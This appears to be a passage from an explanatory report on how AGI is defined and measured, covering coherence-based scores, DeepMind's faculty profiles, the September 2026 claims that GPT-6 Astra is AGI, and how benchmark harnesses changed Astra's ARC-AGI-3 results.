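*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a total score that penalises unevenness. The calculation raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*th root. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak scores count for more, and as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which Chojecki uses for his index. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. The system with nine perfect scores and one zero then gets about 38 percent.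 GPT-4 gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24 percent, down from an ordinary average of 58 percent for GPT-5 (a figure from an earlier version of the scores).

Fourati also chose the range of *p*, and averaging only from 0 to 1 would have given the system with one zero a score of about 74 percent. Fourati defends the measure partly by noting that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles. This is weak support, because GPT-5's scores on a benchmark with easier puzzles would have matched a different total.

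Google DeepMind's 2023 proposal, *Levels of AGI*, classes a system as narrow or general and separately grades its performance against that of skilled adults. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile and "Expert" at least the 90th. A chatbot that does a wide range of tasks about as well as an unskilled person is general, but at the lowest level above "No AI". Someone still has to decide how wide a range of tasks counts as general.

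*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, sets out a more detailed plan for measurement. People and machines would do the same unpublished tasks, covering ten mental faculties. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Each system would get a profile showing its percentile in each faculty, instead of a total score. The paper includes only imaginary profiles and reports no scores for real systems.

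One of these imaginary systems is above the human median in all ten faculties, which is a much higher standard than matching an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be larger, but still well below half.

### Whether human abilities carry over to machines

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how abilities vary among people. A psychologist can infer a good deal about someone's memory from a few short tests, because the abilities involved are usually correlated in people. The same inference is risky for machines. A person who has mastered calculus can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, but GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for that kind of memory. A short program can repeat a thousand digits backwards, but this is no evidence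 that it has any other kind of memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities instead of a small sample. They also cite research showing that many of AI systems' abilities rise with the computing power used in training. Models may therefore have something like a general factor of their own, but their abilities need not fall into the same ten groups as ours.

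Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. Their list of ten faculties also comes from psychology, but only partly matches the one Hendrycks and colleagues use. It includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) as separate faculties, but not mathematics or speed, so a slow system with excellent social skills would look better on it than on the Hendrycks list. Burnell and colleagues expect that a serious weakness in any of the ten would leave a system unable to do some things most people can do. They grant that researchers have yet to demonstrate these links, so equal weights are still a convention.

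The treatment of learning is most relevant to the complaint that definitions miss adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues count learning mainly under long-term memory storage, so a system that can't retain anything new can still score up to 90 percent. Suppose such a system joins an office where 2 percent of the procedures change every week, and it handles 95 percent of the work correctly on the first day. After 50 weeks, only about 36 percent of the original procedures still apply, so it handles about 35 percent of the work correctly, a drop of about 60 points caused by lacking an ability worth only 10 points in the score.

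Evaluators could instead require the system to show learning in every ability. They could teach it something new in each of the ten areas, change part of what they taught and test it again weeks later. A mathematics test might use notation that the system learned the month before. This would take much longer than an ordinary test, and someone would have to decide how much of the material to change. Burnell and colleagues keep learning as a separate faculty, though they think robust systems should acquire and retain knowledge over time. Their profiles don't combine the scores into a total, so a failure to learn would at least be visible.

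The system in the office might also cope by reading an up-to-date handbook. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that long inputs and search tools are inefficient substitutes for memory that break down over days or weeks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, takes a different view in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He considers it a detail whether a system stores memories in its weights or writes them on a scratchpad, and thinks scratchpads have worked surprisingly well. If AGI is defined by what a system can do, Brockman is right that the mechanism matters only if it affects the results. Tests would then have to show whether notes are enough for a year's work.

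### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for the launch, Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and, as Fried reported, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he said "we're into the AGI era now". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would pass most people's threshold, but he also called AGI "blurry".

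Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. It was his third such declaration, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Huang and Nvidia have also defined it as top-tier scores on professional exams in a range of fields, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. A model could achieve those scores without being able to create such a company, so it could qualify as AGI under one definition but not the other.

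The AI critic Gary Marcus, a co-author of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips.

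Marcus referred to a test he had devised with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of its ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus is right to complain about the missing definition, but the test doesn't fit the standard of a well-educated adult very well, since few such adults could write that screenplay. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, objects that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence.

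Forrester concluded that AGI had arrived, using criteria it had published in August 2025. These require a system to learn, collaborate and build tools. But Forrester thinks Astra has reached the first of its four stages, where a system need only work within a specific domain under close supervision, and hardly anyone else would call such a system general.

### The evidence about Astra

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It assesses Astra against tests proposed since Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. For the imitation game, it lists evidence only from earlier GPT models. Astra's results include 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 72.6 percent on OSWorld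 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Without human scores on the same tests, these figures don't show on which of the three Astra is weakest compared with people.

The AGI Society also describes OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof is impressive evidence about OpenAI's technology, but a more capable internal model produced it. Astra's abilities are shown only by its later work formalising and verifying the proof.

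The ARC-AGI-3 result comes closest to testing adaptation. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of games without instructions, so players have to explore, infer the goal and plan. ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models, which were among the leading ones at the time, scored below 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software and 99.9 percent with software that preserves its reasoning between moves.

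ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game efficiently once the game begins. The number of actions doesn't account for what Astra learned in training, which Chollet's formula would count against it.

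ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a new job may have neither.

### The earlier definitions applied to Astra

| Definition | What a verdict requires | What is known about Astra | Verdict |
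|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | The share of valuable work in which it outperforms people | Scores on some kinds of computer work | None yet |
| Legg-Hutter score | Average reward across all computable environments | Nobody can compute it exactly | None; the score has no pass mark |
| Majumdar's axioms | Tasks, weights, pass marks and a budget | Brockman and Huang specified none | None until someone does |
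| Wang | Whether it keeps adapting with too little knowledge and time | It adapts within a game | Depends on whether saved notes count |
| ARC Prize | How efficiently it learns any human skill | Beats the human baseline on most levels of one test | Not established |
| Bennett | Whether it adapts as generally as a human scientist | Strong results in mathematics and unfamiliar games | Not established |
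| Gödel machine | Proof that each rewrite of itself raises expected utility | No sign that it works this way | No |
| Fixed point of improvement | An operator that leaves it unchanged | OpenAI had already built a more capable model | No, if OpenAI's research is the operator |
| Chojecki's scale | Ten scores, a rate of self-improvement and closure tests | No published audit | None yet |
| Continual learning | A basis, and whether Astra ever settles | It can carry notes forward | Depends on the basis |
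| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks for ten abilities | No published scores | None yet |
| Levels of AGI | Percentiles among skilled adults on many tasks | Few direct comparisons with people | None yet |
| Huang's definition in March | Creating a $1 billion company | No such company so far | Not met |
| Forrester, stage one | Learning, collaboration and tool-building in one domain | Forrester judges that it does all three, just barely | Yes |

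The verdicts for the Gödel machine and the fixed point depend on how a system changes, so they don't show whether Astra can do what people do.

The economist Basil Halperin suggested to Roytburg that real interest rates (rates after inflation) could serve as an indirect check on economic definitions. If investors expected AI to speed up growth dramatically, these rates should rise by roughly as much as growth. They have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, but Astra's release added little. The check measures what investors expect, and they may be wrong about Astra or think firms will be slow to use it.

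### Where the system ends

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model run in different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and keep. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is just as large when the setting is the same. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the harness that preserves its state. If the pass mark were 90 percent, it would pass only with the second. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the state-preserving harness even with reasoning set to "none", far above its best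 standard score. TNW also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, in Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They explain that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Preserving the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Bigio and Sanders estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent. If that were the pass mark, Astra would pass with either harness, although its scores are for a different set of games.

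ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also allows fair comparisons between companies' models. OpenAI wants tests to match the way people use its products. OpenAI's approach seems more reasonable for a claim about Astra as a product, since nobody would test a person by erasing their plans after every move.

Burnell and colleagues also favour testing complete systems, but they admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a calculator made its owner cleverer. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet. They recommend giving the human participants the same tools.

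Astra's reasoning can be preserved during a game, but Forrester notes that what it learns is lost when the run ends. A product that saved notes between conversations might still pass the memory tests that GPT-5 failed, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day, but the same model would fail them without the notes. Anyone who grades Astra on long-term memory therefore has to specify beforehand whether the notes count as part of Astra.
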